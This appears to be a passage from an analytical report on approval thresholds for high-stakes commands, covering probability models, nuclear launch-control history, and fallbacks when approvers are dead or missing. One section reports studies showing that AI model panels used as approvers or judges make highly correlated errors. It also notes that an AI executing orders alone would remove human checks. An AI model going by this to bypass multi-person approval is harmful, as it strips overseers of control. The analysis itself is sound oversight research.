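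Their model treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as the same rule because both have τ = 2/3. But in the binomial model, with the worked example's values of c and u, illegitimate commands pass 0.73% of the time under 2-of-3 and 0.009% under 4-of-6, and legitimate ones fail 2.8% and 1.6% of the time. Their probability curves are also rough. In the example they plot, with b = 2.5, the thief's probability of success becomes negative once τ exceeds 0.89. They also assume that the owner's access is independent of the thief's, and they treat being locked out as equal to being robbed, whereas a government has no reason to assume that a blocked defence and a coup do equal harm.

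### When approvers differ

A plain threshold counts every approver equally, even if one is often abroad and another is easily bribed. Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, studied how best to combine credentials such as passwords and keys when each has its own chance of being lost, leaked or stolen. They proved that no sensible rule beats another in every situation. With two keys, for example, whether it is better to require both or only the first depends on those probabilities.

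They found that the best approval rule depends on how likely each credential is to be lost or stolen. Suppose a wallet has several strong keys and a few passwords that its owner often forgets but no thief can obtain. The best rule accepts either any one of these passwords or a majority of the strong keys. With two strong keys and two such passwords, this rule cuts the chance of failure from 2% to 0.6%. Credentials that are easy to steal but never lost, like the answer to a security question, work best when required along with half the strong keys.

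By the same logic, an incorruptible official who is often unreachable should be able to approve alone, while one who is always available but easy to pressure should need several others to approve as well. Letting one official approve alone is dangerous for governments because no official is certain to be incorruptible. If the estimate of her integrity is wrong, whoever corrupts her gains control of the army.

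### Why correlation weakens unanimity

All the figures so far assume that approvers are corrupted independently. Suppose instead that each of the five still has a 5% chance of being corrupt, including a 1% chance that a common cause corrupts them all, such as a faked intelligence report they all believe. Illegitimate commands now pass 1.06% of the time under 3-of-5 and 1.00% under both 4-of-5 and 5-of-5. The figure for 4-of-5 is more than 300 times as high as under independence. Requiring four approvals instead of three still reduces liveness by seven percentage points, but it now reduces safety failures by only 0.06 percentage points. The κ needed to justify the fourth approval rises from 65 to about 120.

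Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a more general model. They use the same κ and the same sum of losses, and let each member's vote depend on a hidden score:

score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε.

Here W is a random influence that every member shares, ε is a separate influence on each member, and a member approves if the score falls below a cut-off. The correlation ρ runs from 0 for independent members to nearly 1 for members who almost always vote alike. Requiring more approvals protects against the separate influences, but it can't remove the effect of W, because W moves every member's score in the same direction.

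Correlation matters most for unanimity, which looks strong because it multiplies small probabilities. Five independent approvers who are each corrupt 5% of the time would all be corrupt with probability 0.05⁵, or 0.00003%. If ρ is 0.6, Li and Hai's formula gives about 0.3%, ten thousand times as high. Requiring all five of these correlated approvers is less safe than requiring three of five independent ones.

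If approvers tend to be missing at the same time, a unanimous panel becomes more live, because the absences fall on fewer occasions. A low threshold, however, protects less against absences, because the spare approvers tend to be missing along with the rest. As both correlations approach 1, every rule behaves like a single approver. In the worked example, each rule would then pass 5% of illegitimate commands and block 10% of legitimate ones.

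Nor can a larger group remove shared error. If each member is right with probability p, which must be above one half, an infinitely large majority still errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the group is wrong 14% of the time, while one member alone is wrong 20% of the time.

### Correlations measured among AI models

Li and Hai tested their probability model on 28 language models, which they asked to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The language models cast 174,384 votes. Among openly available models from different families, the hidden correlation averaged 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that did not, but it varied widely between pairs. If each member of a group is right 80% of the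 time, correlations in the measured range would leave even an infinitely large group, voting by majority, with between 21% and 90% of a single member's error rate. Repeated votes by the same model were almost identical, so a majority of three copies was barely better than one copy.

They then chose thresholds using half the items and tested them on the other half, for values of κ from 0.25 to 4. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold according to κ while assuming independence lowered the loss to 52.50, and also allowing for correlation lowered it to 50.77, so about four-fifths of the improvement came from taking κ into account.

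Correlation could still matter a great deal for a command quorum, because this result comes from tests of modest values of κ and ordinary mistakes. High thresholds for military commands are meant to prevent very rare events, for which the assumption of independence is most misleading. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that correlations between pairs of models understated how often all of them failed together by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended tasks.

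Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured directly how little reassurance a unanimous panel can give. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If the judges had erred independently, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Kohli converts such correlations into a number of independent votes with the formula

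k/(1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their recorded errors. With φ = 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6.

Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence for a proposal than near-unanimous approval. Li and Hai describe a nine-member panel on which eight approvals are stronger evidence than nine, because the members' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. A good proposal that passes normally has a dissenter or two, while a bad one that passes tends to win every vote. Similarly, if every official signs an order for a domestic deployment at once, the case may be clear, or the president may control them all.

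Choosing models from different companies does not reliably prevent correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Kohli found only slightly more correlation within families than between them, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Li and Hai found no clear family effect after allowing for ability and task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test on legal questions, the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

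These findings apply directly if a government uses AI agents as approvers, and indirectly if its human approvers all rely on similar AI summaries of the evidence. They are less informative about people judging for themselves. Kohli estimated that panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. But the annotators were strangers labelling sentences. Ministers who owe their jobs to the same president and attend the same briefing may vote less independently.

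### Choosing a threshold when nobody knows the inputs

The main weakness of these models is that nobody has measured c, u or κ for officials facing a coup. Unannounced drills could give a fair estimate of how often officials are reachable in peacetime, though not during an attack. No drill can reveal who would join a plot, and some officials may not know whether they would. Even for ordinary passwords and keys, Mouallem and Eyal knew of no public statistics on how often each kind fails. Records of thefts and losses from shared-key systems help only a little, because few of those key holders faced a gunman or a head of state.

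The chance c also depends on plotters, who can choose which officials to approach and wait until enough have agreed. Suppose each official had a 5% chance of being corrupt each month, independent of earlier months. Over ten years, a patient plotter would have about a 13% chance of finding three corrupt officials at once in a group of five, and about a 0.4% chance of finding four. The 0.12% in the worked example applies to a single occasion that the plotter didn't choose.

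A designer can still check whether a choice holds up over a range of plausible values. Li and Hai recommend this for κ. The expected loss of each rule is a straight line in κ, so the points where the lines cross show which rule is best over each interval. Repeating the calculation for several values of c and u gives the range of κ over which 3-of-5 is the best rule:

| | u = 5% | u = 10% | u = 30% |
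|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1% | 1.2 to 2,200 | 8.3 to 7,400 | 140 to 31,000 |
| c = 5% | 0.05 to 19 | 0.38 to 65 | 6.2 to 270 |
| c = 20% | 0.006 to 0.42 | 0.04 to 1.4 | 0.65 to 6.0 |

A lower threshold is better below each range, and a higher one is better above it. If κ is 10, 3-of-5 is best in five of the nine cases. 4-of-5 is better in the whole bottom row, and 2-of-5 is better when c is 1% and u is 30%.

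Counting cases doesn't account for how much loss each mistake causes. Loss here is scaled so that blocking every legitimate command gives a loss of 1. With κ still at 10 and u at 10%, choosing 3-of-5 when c is 20% adds 0.44 to the expected loss compared with 4-of-5, while choosing 4-of-5 when c is 5% adds only 0.06 compared with 3-of-5. A designer who can't tell which value of c is right would therefore do better to require four approvals. At κ = 1, though, 3-of-5 is better for both values of c.

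The same test can include an attack on the approvers. If two approvers are already dead when a tenth of legitimate emergencies begin, wrongly choosing 4-of-5 at κ = 10 adds 0.13 and wrongly choosing 3-of-5 adds 0.37. On these numbers, requiring four approvals is still the more cautious choice, even though the system could not act in one legitimate emergency out of ten unless someone replaced the dead approvers.

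## How nuclear forces balance reliable launch against unauthorized launch

The designers of nuclear command systems had no measured values of c, u or κ either, but they still had to decide how many people a launch should require. The American political scientist Peter Feaver called their problem the always/never dilemma. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019) quotes his description of it: leaders want high assurance that the weapons "will always work when directed" and "will never be used in the absence of authorized direction". Measures that help with one aim tend to hurt the other. If field commanders may fire without asking, an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a frightened commander can start a nuclear war. Requiring several confirmations from the capital for every launch removes that danger, but a surprise attack may destroy the missiles while commanders wait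 for confirmation.

"Always" roughly corresponds to liveness and "never" to safety. But "never" also covers accidents, which more approvers can't prevent because they happen without anyone's approval. Blair (2015), a former launch crew member for the Minuteman, a US missile kept in underground silos, quotes a warning from the 1962 crew manual. After one kind of alarm, about half the conditions for launch already held, and a single further error or malfunction could start a countdown. As a last resort, a security team parked a truck on the silo lid, hoping it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened.

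"Authorized" is also weaker than "legitimate", since it means only that the person entitled to give the order gave it. If a president ordered a strike during a psychotic episode, a prompt launch would satisfy both halves of Feaver's rule, but a command quorum that let the order through would have violated safety.

Nuclear states also have a special reason to value liveness. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, explain that the credibility of deterrence is thought to depend on being able to launch even after a surprise attack. An enemy who doubts it would face retaliation may be more willing to strike, so an unreliable launch system can do harm before anyone gives an order. Deterrence gives a government much less reason to favour speed when it chooses a threshold for domestic drone deployments.

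Feaver distinguished two ways of balancing reliable launch against unauthorized launch. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the weapons under central authority, which favours preventing unauthorized launch. Under delegative control, lower-ranking commanders have both the authority and the ability to use them, which favours reliable launch. Arceneaux objects that every state must eventually give the people who operate the weapons the ability to fire them, so the useful question is when. He calls control delegative if this happens in peacetime, conditional if it happens early in a crisis, and assertive if it happens late. A peacetime quorum threshold can therefore be misleading if officials plan to relax it as soon as tension rises.

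### One person decides and many carry it out

Only the president may order the use of US nuclear weapons. The rule first appeared in writing in 1948, before either superpower had intercontinental missiles, so short warning times cannot have been its original reason. Officials disagree about whether the defence secretary must confirm that an order came from the president. Lewis and Tertrais conclude that neither the secretary nor the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior military adviser, has a veto. Nobody in Congress or the courts can lawfully stop the order either, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017).

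Carrying out the order takes many more people. For a Minuteman launch, the usual steps are:

1. The president chooses a strike plan and calls the military command centre at the Pentagon.
2. An officer there challenges the caller to prove his identity, and the president answers with a code from a card.
3. The military turns the order into a message of about 150 characters, which contains the plan, the timing and the codes that unlock the weapons.
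4. Two officers in an underground launch centre check that the message is genuine. They take two keys from a safe and turn them at the same moment. The switches are 12 feet apart, as the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes, so one person cannot turn both.
5. The two keys together produce one "launch vote". The missiles fire only after a second vote, which comes from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

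When both votes come from launch centres, four officers in two places must act, which is stricter than letting any four officers launch. Suppose five launch centres, each with a crew of two, can send votes to the same missiles. Ten officers can form 210 groups of four, but only ten of those groups consist of two complete crews. With the illustrative chances used earlier, in which each person is corrupt 5% of the time and unavailable 10% of the time, two whole crews would be corrupt 0.006% of the time. A plain 4-of-10 rule would let corrupt officers launch 0.10% of the time, about 16 times as often. But requiring two whole crews would make a valid order fail 0.55% of the time instead of 0.0009%, because one missing officer disables a whole crew.

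A launch centre can also try to inhibit an authorized launch, but several others can override it, according to a code controller cited in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an article for an Air Force missile wing. If one centre could inhibit a launch permanently, a single dissenting or captured crew would be a blocking set. With the override, a saboteur needs allies to block a launch. However, the equipment only counts commands, so a rule that lets several crews overrule a saboteur may also let several rogue crews overrule an honest one.

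Sources disagree about whether the two-crew rule always holds. The controller told Wiese that one crew can't launch alone. Lewis and Tertrais, citing Blair, write that the two officers in one centre can launch up to 50 missiles in some circumstances. Such an exception would keep a launch possible if an attack had destroyed the other centres, but it would halve the number of people needed to misuse the missiles.

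The Pentagon officer checks that the caller is the president, and the crews check that the message is genuine, but none of them votes on whether the strike is wise or lawful. An attacker would have to get past several people to launch without the president, but a president who wants to launch without good reason faces no second vote. The system combines a strong quorum for execution with a 1-of-1 rule for the decision. An AI system that carried out orders by itself would remove the execution quorum and leave only the 1-of-1 rule.

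The crews could refuse to turn their keys, but the Air Force tries to select people who won't refuse. Wiese describes a screening programme that removes people who might launch without orders and also those less likely to turn their keys when ordered. This makes sense if every presidential order is legitimate, but if one isn't, the screening has removed some of the people most likely to stop it. Screening also makes the crews behave more alike, so adding more crews offers little extra protection against a bad order with valid codes.

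In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly improvised a second approval by telling the military not to act on White House orders, especially nuclear ones, unless he or the secretary of state had cleared them. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, notes that Schlesinger later seemed to contradict this. He said in an interview that he had only wanted to protect the chain of command from hotheads on the White House staff. If he did give the instruction, it had no clear legal force against an order from Nixon himself, and would have worked only if officers had obeyed Schlesinger over the president.

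Davis, a former Pentagon official, wants to require an independent authority's assent to any first use of nuclear weapons. The usual objection is that this would take too long, but the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that an immediate decision is needed only in exceptional cases, and that in most others there would be time to involve several people. A country considering a first strike can usually wait longer than one with missiles already heading toward it.

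### The dispute over eight zeros

The unlocking code in the launch message is meant to stop crews from launching on their own. Blair maintains that until 1977 it could not stop Minuteman crews, because the code was 00000000 and every crew knew it. In a 2014 document for Congress, the Air Force replied that such a code "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile.

Blair's evidence comes partly from the crews' technical manuals. The 1973 edition has a picture of a panel with eight dials, all at zero, and gives this as their setting "under normal conditions". The launch checklist included turning a switch beside the dials but had no step for entering a code, which suggests that crews didn't enter a different code in wartime. Blair also says from experience that the dials stayed at zero during the launch procedure. The 1978 edition added a step for inserting an unlock code.

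The strongest evidence comes from a declassified internal history of 1977 by Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles, and doesn't depend on anyone's memory of the digits. Blair quotes its account of a programme called Rivet Save, which removed the enabling code from the launch centres and fitted panels that needed a code from higher command. So before the change, crews already had the code, whatever it was, and two crews acting together had everything they needed to launch. Even if the Air Force is right about the zeros, the lock would have given little protection against the people it was supposed to restrain.

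Keeping the code in the launch centre made a valid launch more reliable, because the code couldn't get lost on its way to the crews, but it defeated the purpose of the lock. After 1977, crews held only the keys, and higher command held the code. This makes an unauthorized launch much harder, but crews cannot carry out even a valid order if the code doesn't reach them.

Staffing drove the change more than fear of rogue crews did. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by having fewer crews. The remaining officers would have to work more often, so it decided to let one member of each pair sleep during a shift. According to Blair, crews had long been sleeping on duty in breach of the two-person rule, and the Air Force had ignored it. The Air Force fixed the lock when it wanted to relax the rule openly.

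Officials who must approve drone deployments would face similar temptations. A minister tired of midnight calls might lend her card to an aide, and technicians might store a spare credential so that an exercise doesn't fail. Fewer than three people would then be making a decision that legally requires three approvals.

### Submarine B-59

The best-known case of one officer preventing a nuclear launch occurred on the Soviet submarine B-59, but it is uncertain whether any rule required his consent. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US destroyers tracked the submarine and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) includes ships' logs that record the signals and the submarine's surfacing that evening. It also lists a Soviet report from September 1962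 with plans to put a nuclear torpedo on each submarine in the brigade. The US Navy did not know about these torpedoes. Washington had described its signals to Moscow, but the Soviet captains later said they never received the message (National Security Archive, 2012).

Only later recollections describe what happened on board. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team, gave his account in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. The temperature had reached 45 to 50°C, men were fainting, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact headquarters. After an especially loud explosion, Savitsky wondered aloud whether war had begun and ordered the nuclear torpedo readied. He then consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, a political officer, and decided to surface. Burr and Blanton report that the other submarine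 commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given that order.

Other accounts put the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022) summarizes a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade and was not on B-59. In his version, low-flying US aircraft convinced Savitsky that he was under attack, and he called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment blocked the stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. Peace News reports a similar account from Anatoly Leonenko, an officer on B-59, as retold by the historian Serhii Plokhy.

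Arkhipov described the voyage in a 1997 talk, translated in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He confirmed that US aircraft had fired near the submarine and blinded the captain with searchlights, and that the captain could have dived and gone to war by mistake. He did not mention a vote or say that he helped prevent this. He was trying to defend the navy's reputation, so these omissions are weak evidence that nothing more happened.

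In the usual telling, Savitsky needed the consent of all three senior officers, and Arkhipov refused. The Arms Control Association's *Apocalypse Averted* presents this rule as fact. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) says only that the story is usually told this way. Orlov recalled Savitsky consulting the others, but mentioned no rule requiring him to.

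Testimony from the other submarines points to different rules. Ketov recalled an admiral telling captains to use the nuclear torpedo if an attack holed the hull, above or below the water, or if Moscow ordered it. Stricker quotes this instruction in *Cuban Missile Crisis* and adds that one designated officer on each submarine held the keys needed to load the torpedo. When Captain Nikolai Shumkov of B-130 ordered his torpedoes prepared, the officer guarding the nuclear one warned him that arming it required permission from headquarters. Shumkov later told his subordinates that he had never meant to fire it. The Soviet documents that might show which rule applied were still classified in 2022, according to the National Security Archive.

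B-59 is therefore poor evidence that a formal three-person threshold stopped a nuclear launch, but better evidence that a second senior officer can matter even without a veto. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov stayed on the tower and saw the signals, so he also had information that Savitsky lacked. A quorum likewise benefits if at least one member can observe the situation from a different place than the others.

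### Russia and China

Russia may come closer than the United States to requiring several people to make the launch decision itself. Its military doctrine gives the decision to the president, but Lewis and Tertrais cite a Russian expert, Valery Yarynich, who wrote that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff prepare the authorization together. Blair says that in Soviet times the president and the minister each sent a code, and the chief of staff combined them with his own. If the system still works this way, Lewis and Tertrais think a launch may be impossible without all three.

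Requiring all three leaders to approve a launch would be a 3-of-3 rule on paper, but the president chooses the other two, so they may not be independent. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) also expects Russia to move warheads to their launch bases and remove technical locks early in a crisis. The military would then be more able to launch without the three leaders.

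China has put more of its safeguards into carrying out a launch order. In their 2019 survey, Lewis and Tertrais judged that the decision to launch probably belonged to Xi Jinping alone, although formal authority rests with the Central Military Commission, which he chairs. But China kept warheads apart from missiles, and one analyst they cite believes that each had its own chain of command. Several steps in a launch needed at least two officers, and a failed check at any step would automatically abort the launch. Arceneaux regards this kind of late delegation as the least likely to cause an unintended nuclear war, but it gives an enemy who strikes first more chances to interrupt the response.

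Submarines make this approach difficult because a boat on patrol has to carry its warheads and missiles together. Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines, relies more on its crews. Its defence ministry said in 2007 that coded locks were not relevant there because so many people must act together to launch. US submarines also had no external code until about 1997. A large crew can replace a code as protection against one rogue officer, but it offers less protection if the captain persuades the others that war has begun.

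### What decades of operation can show

There has been no known unauthorized nuclear launch, and Minuteman has been on duty since 1962. This is good evidence that two-person crews and split controls can work for decades in large organizations, but weaker evidence of how unlikely a failure is. If each year carried the same independent 1% chance of an unauthorized Minuteman launch, the system would still have a 53% chance of getting through 64 years without one. The record is strong evidence only against annual chances above about 4.6%, where 64 years without an unauthorized launch would happen less than one time in twenty.

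Shifts in launch centres aren't independent trials, so counting each one separately would greatly overstate the strength of the record. Crews use the same equipment, training and procedures, and before 1977 they shared a weakness in the lock. Nobody knows how often someone tried to launch without authority, and if nobody tried, the record would be the same whether the safeguard was weak or strong.

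Near misses provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Blair cites an Air Force list of nearly 1,500 reportable nuclear-weapon incidents between 2009 and 2013, including intentional violations of safety rules. Many were equipment faults, so the list is not a count of near-launches. The most serious cases may also stay secret the longest. The public did not learn about the B-59 incident until 1995. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) concludes that conditions at sea might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

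The evidence on liveness is weaker still. Wiese reports that crews practise emergency war orders every month in a simulator. These exercises can reveal a broken procedure or a slow crew, but communications are intact, commanders are alive, and the officers turning the keys know that nobody will be killed.

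## What happens when the people who must approve are dead or unreachable

A nuclear strike on a capital could kill everyone entitled to order a response, which military planners call decapitation. Governments have prepared four kinds of fallback for it:

- Predelegation gives subordinates authority in advance to act under stated conditions.
- Devolution transfers the leader's authority to named successors.
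- Sealed instructions record the leader's decision for someone to open after the leader's death.
- A dead-hand system passes on or triggers the power to retaliate when an attack appears to have destroyed the leadership.

Any fallback requires a person or machine to conclude that the normal approvers are gone. If that conclusion comes too late, a decapitation strike will have succeeded. If it is false, subordinates or machines may start a war while the people with the right to decide are still alive.

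### Eisenhower's advance orders

In late 1956, President Dwight Eisenhower gave air defence forces advance authority to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and, in late 1959, instructions for the heads of the Atlantic Command, the European Command and Strategic Air Command. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, count up to seven commanders who held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

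Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes the attacks that could justify using nuclear weapons: a submarine launching missiles at the United States, an attack on a major US force, a major assault on foreign territory where such forces were stationed, and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. The European commander could have responded with nuclear weapons even if Warsaw Pact troops had overrun US forces in West Germany using only conventional weapons.

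A 1964 White House memorandum published by the National Security Archive shows that the commanders could attack incoming bombers, or submarines about to fire, without consulting the president. In other cases they had to "make every effort" to reach him, as far as their command's survival allowed. If the Soviets attacked only US forces overseas, a commander could strike the attacking "hostile forces" but not Soviet territory. The head of Strategic Air Command could order an attack on the Soviet Union if Soviet strategic forces had attacked the United States and he could not reach the president.

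The commander judged whether these conditions held. Eisenhower wanted it to be "very clear" that the commander "knew in fact" that a nuclear attack on the country had occurred. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, still worried in January 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and nobody could have reversed the resulting strike.

A technical lock could not enforce the conditions either. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander who might have to act with all communications cut needs everything required to issue a valid order, so he can also make an unauthorized order look valid to the people below him. Letting up to seven commanders each launch alone comes close to a 1-of-7 rule, which provides high liveness but little safety. In 1957 Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that he would destroy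 Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack, although none of the scenarios Burr describes would have allowed that.

John F. Kennedy left the instructions in place, although an adviser warned him that a subordinate could start a nuclear war on his own. Lyndon Johnson approved nearly identical ones in March 1964. By 1968 a plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two countries, and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack.

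The government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of these powers in 1976, but Blair (1993) maintained in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that predelegation lasted at least until the mid-1980s. Whether it exists today is secret.

### Sealed letters and successors

In Britain, each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commander of each nuclear-armed submarine. It stays sealed in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. The full list of checks is secret, but the historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The letter may order the commander to retaliate, to hold fire or to use his own judgement. If the commander wrongly concludes that the government has been destroyed, he could carry out a decision that a living prime minister would have changed.

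A successor can respond to the actual crisis, unlike a letter written beforehand. The US presidency passes to the vice president, then to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the cabinet. Feaver and Geers think this could take too long in a nuclear war, and doubt that more than a handful of these people would be ready to run one. Military command could instead pass from the president to the defence secretary and then to senior officers, but this would give the military great power on uncertain legal grounds.

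Devolution also raises the problem of "multiple presidents". If the defence secretary loses contact with the president and takes command, and the president then regains contact, subordinates may receive orders from both, and each may honestly believe that he is in charge.

Iran had to use a succession plan in 2026, after US and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 1, 2026* (2026) describes a three-member Leadership Council that was to hold his powers until clerics chose a successor. The council consisted of the president, the head of the judiciary and a newly appointed cleric, and had reportedly met twice by 1 March, the day after the war began.

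The council may not have controlled the armed forces. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera that military units were isolated and acting on "general instructions" given in advance (Arab Times, *Iran's military units are acting independently*, 2026). He said an attack on Oman, which had been mediating for Iran, was "not our choice". The newspaper noted that this could be an excuse. If his account was true, Iran had living successors who could not stop orders issued before they took over.

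Iran also fired far less at Israel after the first day. The Institute for the Study of War counted at least 20 barrages on 28 February and four in the 24 hours ending the next afternoon, Washington time. But the strikes had destroyed missile launchers as well as killing commanders, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of losing commanders.

### When Minuteman crews stop answering

The Minuteman force has a fallback in case the crews who carry out launch orders are lost. Every six hours, a crew must answer a prompt by sending its missiles what amounts to a stand-down command. If the crew does not respond within ten minutes, the missiles begin to accept launch commands from an airborne command post, as The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explains.

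The crew therefore counts as gone once a timer runs out without a response. Silence alone would be a reckless basis for a launch, but the missiles still need a valid launch code from outside, so nothing fires if the crew has merely missed the prompt. Robert Hopkins, a former Air Force pilot quoted by The War Zone, adds that any other launch centre can answer for a silent one, and that airborne posts are not normally in the air to respond.

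The fallback lets someone else deliver the order, but the same people must still give it, so an intruder who kills a crew gains no authority to launch. The fallback doesn't help if the president and all his successors are dead, or if no aircraft with the right equipment can take off in time.

### Who decides in Perimeter

The Soviet Union prepared for the loss of the leaders themselves. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985 and still exists. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, describes how a launch would work:

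1. The early-warning system detects a missile attack, and the leadership issues a "preliminary command". This launches nothing, but it enables reserve command posts to transmit a launch order.
2. The reserve posts wait for the order from the central command post.
3. If they lose contact with the leadership and have positive confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, they can issue the order themselves.
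4. Command missiles fly over the country and broadcast the order. Surviving missiles in silos then launch without any action by their crews.

Accounts conflict over the third step. Blair, who interviewed designers and operators of the system, described it in 1993 as almost wholly automatic. Once the general staff had switched it on, if the equipment detected nearby explosions and a break in communications, it would form the launch order, and a small team would only carry out mechanical procedures. Blair also described a test in November 1984 in which a command missile relayed an order to a distant missile, which then took off. The test is good evidence that the relay worked, but not that a machine would have made the decision.

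In the journalist David Hoffman's account, which The War Zone quotes, a Soviet leader who was unsure whether missiles were really coming could leave the decision to strike to three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker instead of ordering an immediate strike. According to a 2009 article in *Wired*, as summarized by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, one man would make the decision.

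The evidence suggests that a launch required a human decision, at least in Soviet times. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) reports that Valery Yarynich, the Soviet colonel who was Blair's source, later clarified that people in a protected command post had the final say. A Communist Party official also complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had received too little attention. He would have had no reason to complain if the system were already fully automatic.

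Viktor Khalin, a retired general who helped modernize the system after 2005, has written that it can now work in "automated" and "automatic" modes. In the automatic mode, nobody has to make a new decision once the leadership has switched the system on and its conditions are met. Podvig replies that this capability existed in the 1980s too, and that the difference between the modes may be small. If an officer's job is to turn a key when a red light comes on, wiring the light to the key changes little. Having three officers watch the same light would add little protection, since a faulty sensor would mislead them all.

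Officers do not always act on the signals they receive. Podvig recounts that a Soviet command centre once sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness, and the others recognized the error. The divisions were deciding whether to prepare for a launch, not whether to fire, so the case is only partial evidence that a bunker crew would hesitate.

A false judgement at the third step could start an all-out nuclear war. RAND, a US research organization, treats the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear conflict. The preliminary command reduces the risk, because a faulty sensor has no effect until the leaders have enabled the system. But an attack that the early-warning system missed could kill the leaders before they enabled it.

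### How a fallback can help a conspirator

Replacing missing approvers with deputies already gives a leader a way around an official who refuses. If the fallback lowers the threshold instead, he doesn't even need a compliant deputy. Such a fallback is meant to keep the system working after an attack, but it also gives a plotter a reason to attack. If a 3-of-5 rule drops to two approvals when one official is missing, a plotter who controls two officials only has to make a third disappear.

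In *Paralysis Proofs*, Zhang, Daian and colleagues studied this problem in shared digital wallets. In their basic example, all three owners must sign, but if one disappears, the other two can sign without her. Two dishonest owners could cheat by pretending the third has disappeared. To prevent this, the two must first post a public challenge on a blockchain, a shared record that they can't censor. If the third owner answers within a set time, her signature is still required.

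Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in requiring a majority of whoever survives. If a majority of four people must approve, three approvals are needed, so when one person dies, each survivor has a veto. Requiring only a majority of the survivors would let two of them overrule the third. They forbid such a change. By the same reasoning, a 3-of-5 quorum should lower its threshold only when fewer than three officials survive, and should then require all the survivors. A plotter who controls two officials would have to remove the other three.

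Replacing the missing official with a deputy is another way to keep the threshold at three. The figures below use the same illustrative chances as before, 5% that each official is corrupt and 10% that each is unavailable. In the first column of results, plotters can remove one honest official, and in the second, an attack has killed two.

| Rule when an official is missing | Illegitimate command passes | Legitimate command blocked after two deaths |
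|---|---|---|
| Seat stays empty, three must approve | 0.12% | 27% |
| Threshold falls to two | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Independent deputy takes the seat, three must approve | 0.22% | 0.86% |
| Deputy chosen by the plotters takes the seat, three must approve | 2.3% | 0.86% |

Replacing a missing official with an independent deputy is better for both safety and liveness than lowering the approval threshold. But if the president is the plotter and appoints all the deputies, he gains as much from removing an official as he would if the threshold fell. Each deputy must also be in a different place from the official when an attack comes, and must take over before the deadline.

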